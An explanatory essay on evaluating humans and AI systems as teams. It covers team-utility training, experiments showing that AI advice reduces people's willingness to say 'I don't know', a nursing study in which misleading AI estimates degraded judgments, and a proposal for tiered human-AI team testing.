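Suppose System A is right 90% of the time on 50 cases and 70% of the time on another 50, and states its confidence accurately. System B is right 90% of the time on 70 cases and 50% of the time on the other 30.

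| | Accuracy alone | Points from accepted answers | Points from cases the person solves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| System B | 78% | 56 | 15 | 71 |

System B makes more mistakes, but mostly in cases where it warns the person, so the person can rely on it more often and do less work.

Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected points instead of the models' own accuracy. On one artificial dataset, the new model's accuracy fell from about 86% to 69%, while the team's average score rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On four real datasets, which covered credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital, expected points usually rose, but the points the simulated team actually earned fell on all four. The paper therefore shows that the most accurate model is not always the best one for a team, but not that developers can yet train a better one for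 real work.

No people took part either. The paper's imaginary user is perfectly rational and knows exactly how far to trust the AI, although Kulveit and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people struggle to predict complicated models. Real users have to learn how far to trust an AI, which should be easier if its mistakes follow a pattern, as when a driver discovers that a car's autopilot is unreliable in sun glare. Users can't anticipate mistakes this way if an AI makes fewer of them but they are more scattered.

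### Advice that people should have ignored

A partner also has to know when to say "I don't know". A person who says so can then pass the case to someone else or look for more information, but an AI that always has an answer may make people less likely to say it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

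Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from a language model. The researchers chose a model that nearly always got these questions wrong so that they could separate the effect of having advice from the benefit of good advice.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last, where the advice appeared automatically, as it often does in search engines, the rate fell from 35% to 1%.

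When no money was at stake, people without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, while those with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The group without AI got more right despite answering fewer questions, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 with access to AI.

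Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Even with this incentive, access to AI nearly doubled confidence, from 37.7 to 73.5. But people asked for advice less often and were right more often when they had it. In the experiment that reminded them of the payment before every question, those with AI declined to answer 8% of the time, up from 2% without payment, while those without AI declined 41% of the time. Larger sums might have narrowed this gap further.

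The experiments don't show what happens when the advice is usually good. Most people know from experience that AI answers are often right, so following one about an obscure film is more reasonable than it looks here. People declined to answer less often, which would even be good if their new answers were correct. Their increased confidence is harder to justify, because they couldn't tell from the advice that the AI was unreliable on this subject.

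### Averages that hide the worst cases

Nurses have much more information to work with than people guessing at film details, but bad advice misled them too. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), researchers describe their own study, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review ten past intensive care cases and rate how worried they were about each patient. Good performance meant being more worried about patients who were heading for an emergency and less worried about the rest.

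Participants reviewed cases without AI, with an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both. When the estimates were most accurate, participants did 53 to 67% better than without AI. When the estimates were most misleading, they did 96 to 120% worse. A drop of more than 100% means, in effect, that they worried more about the wrong patients.

Working alone, the nurses and the AI had different strengths, and the AI struggled with some cases that the nurses found easy. A simple calculation of their best possible joint performance would have looked promising, but the nurses did not reliably notice when the AI was wrong, so they lost their advantage on the cases where the team needed it. The notes barely helped. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), they sometimes contained data that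 contradicted the AI's estimate, but the solid red bar displaying the estimate overshadowed the notes.

An average could easily hide this. Suppose the AI improved performance by 60% on 19 cases out of 20 and made it 108% worse on the other one. The average would still be a gain of about 52%. Whether a hospital should accept that depends on how much harm the bad case does, as it did with the missed tumours, and the hospital can't weigh that harm from the average alone.

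The researchers therefore recommend Joint Activity Testing, in which evaluators watch people use the AI on cases where it does well, moderately and badly, and report the results for each group separately. Because evaluators include the bad cases deliberately, the test shows how much damage a mistake can do but not how often one will occur, so a hospital also needs the AI's ordinary error rate. The study's participants were mostly students rating old cases, whereas on a ward, colleagues and repeated checks might catch a mistake later.

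### Testing the team

Kulveit and colleagues want the whole field to move in this direction. Instead of asking whether a system working alone beats people, they would ask how much better people can do with its help. They propose three tiers of testing:

1. Tests of the AI alone, which are fast and cheap, to screen for basic abilities.
2. Substitutes for team tests, such as simulated users, while developers work out how people and the AI should interact.
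3. Tests with real participants, mainly for systems that are close to release.

Besides the quality of the result, they would measure things such as how much people learn, whether people rely on the AI when they should, how much mental effort they spend, and how well the pair recovers from misunderstandings. As a first test, they suggest giving programmers real problems from open-source software. Some programmers would work alone, some alongside an AI, and some by exchanging work with it. The AI would also work on the problems by itself. The programmers would take a test without AI before and after, to show whether they had gained or lost skill.

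Kulveit and colleagues argue that tests influence what developers build, so rewarding AI for beating people encourages companies to build replacements for workers. They say it also neglects skills that matter only when working with others, such as asking a good question or admitting uncertainty. The second point seems stronger, because developers have little reason to improve an ability that no test rewards. The first seems weaker because companies would save money by automating work even if the benchmarks changed.

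One objection to testing people and machines as a team is that it takes more time and money. Evaluators have to recruit people, get ethical approval and wait for results, while an automated test can run overnight. Kulveit and colleagues reply that laboratories could share equipment and a pool of participants, start with small studies, and keep full team tests for systems nearing release. Drug companies already pay specialist firms to recruit people for trials. The reply is convincing for a medical product that will stay in use for years, but less so for a general chatbot, which people use for thousands of tasks and which its developer may replace within months.

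Simulated users would be cheaper, but they could miss the problem that evaluators most need to find. Kulveit and colleagues accept that language models simulating people probably show too little bias, tiredness, emotion and variety, and would use them only for early screening. A simulated nurse who calmly checked every estimate against the patient's data would not have revealed the problem with the red bar.

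Real people vary in skill and motivation, and results from studies of them are hard to repeat. Kulveit and colleagues recommend larger samples, testing the same people under several conditions, and measuring how good each person already is at working with AI. Asking users whether the AI helped is no substitute for these methods. In a 2025 METR study cited by AI Frontiers, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge their own speed.

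Tasks where the person adds nothing are a harder problem. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they rightly say that tests of the AI alone measure something different and should continue. But a good team test also includes the AI working alone, and the AI may outperform the team. The 2024 and 2026 analyses suggest that this will happen often when the AI is the stronger partner, in which case a programme meant to encourage cooperation would produce evidence for replacing people.

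Evaluators should report that result too, but first they should check what the person was doing. If a doctor only approves or rejects a finished diagnosis, the test has covered just one way of working together, and probably a poor one. The doctor might add more by examining the patient, by giving an opinion before seeing the AI's, or by handling only the cases the AI passes on. If none of these helps, keeping the doctor in the decision makes the diagnosis worse, and the hospital needs some other reason to do it.
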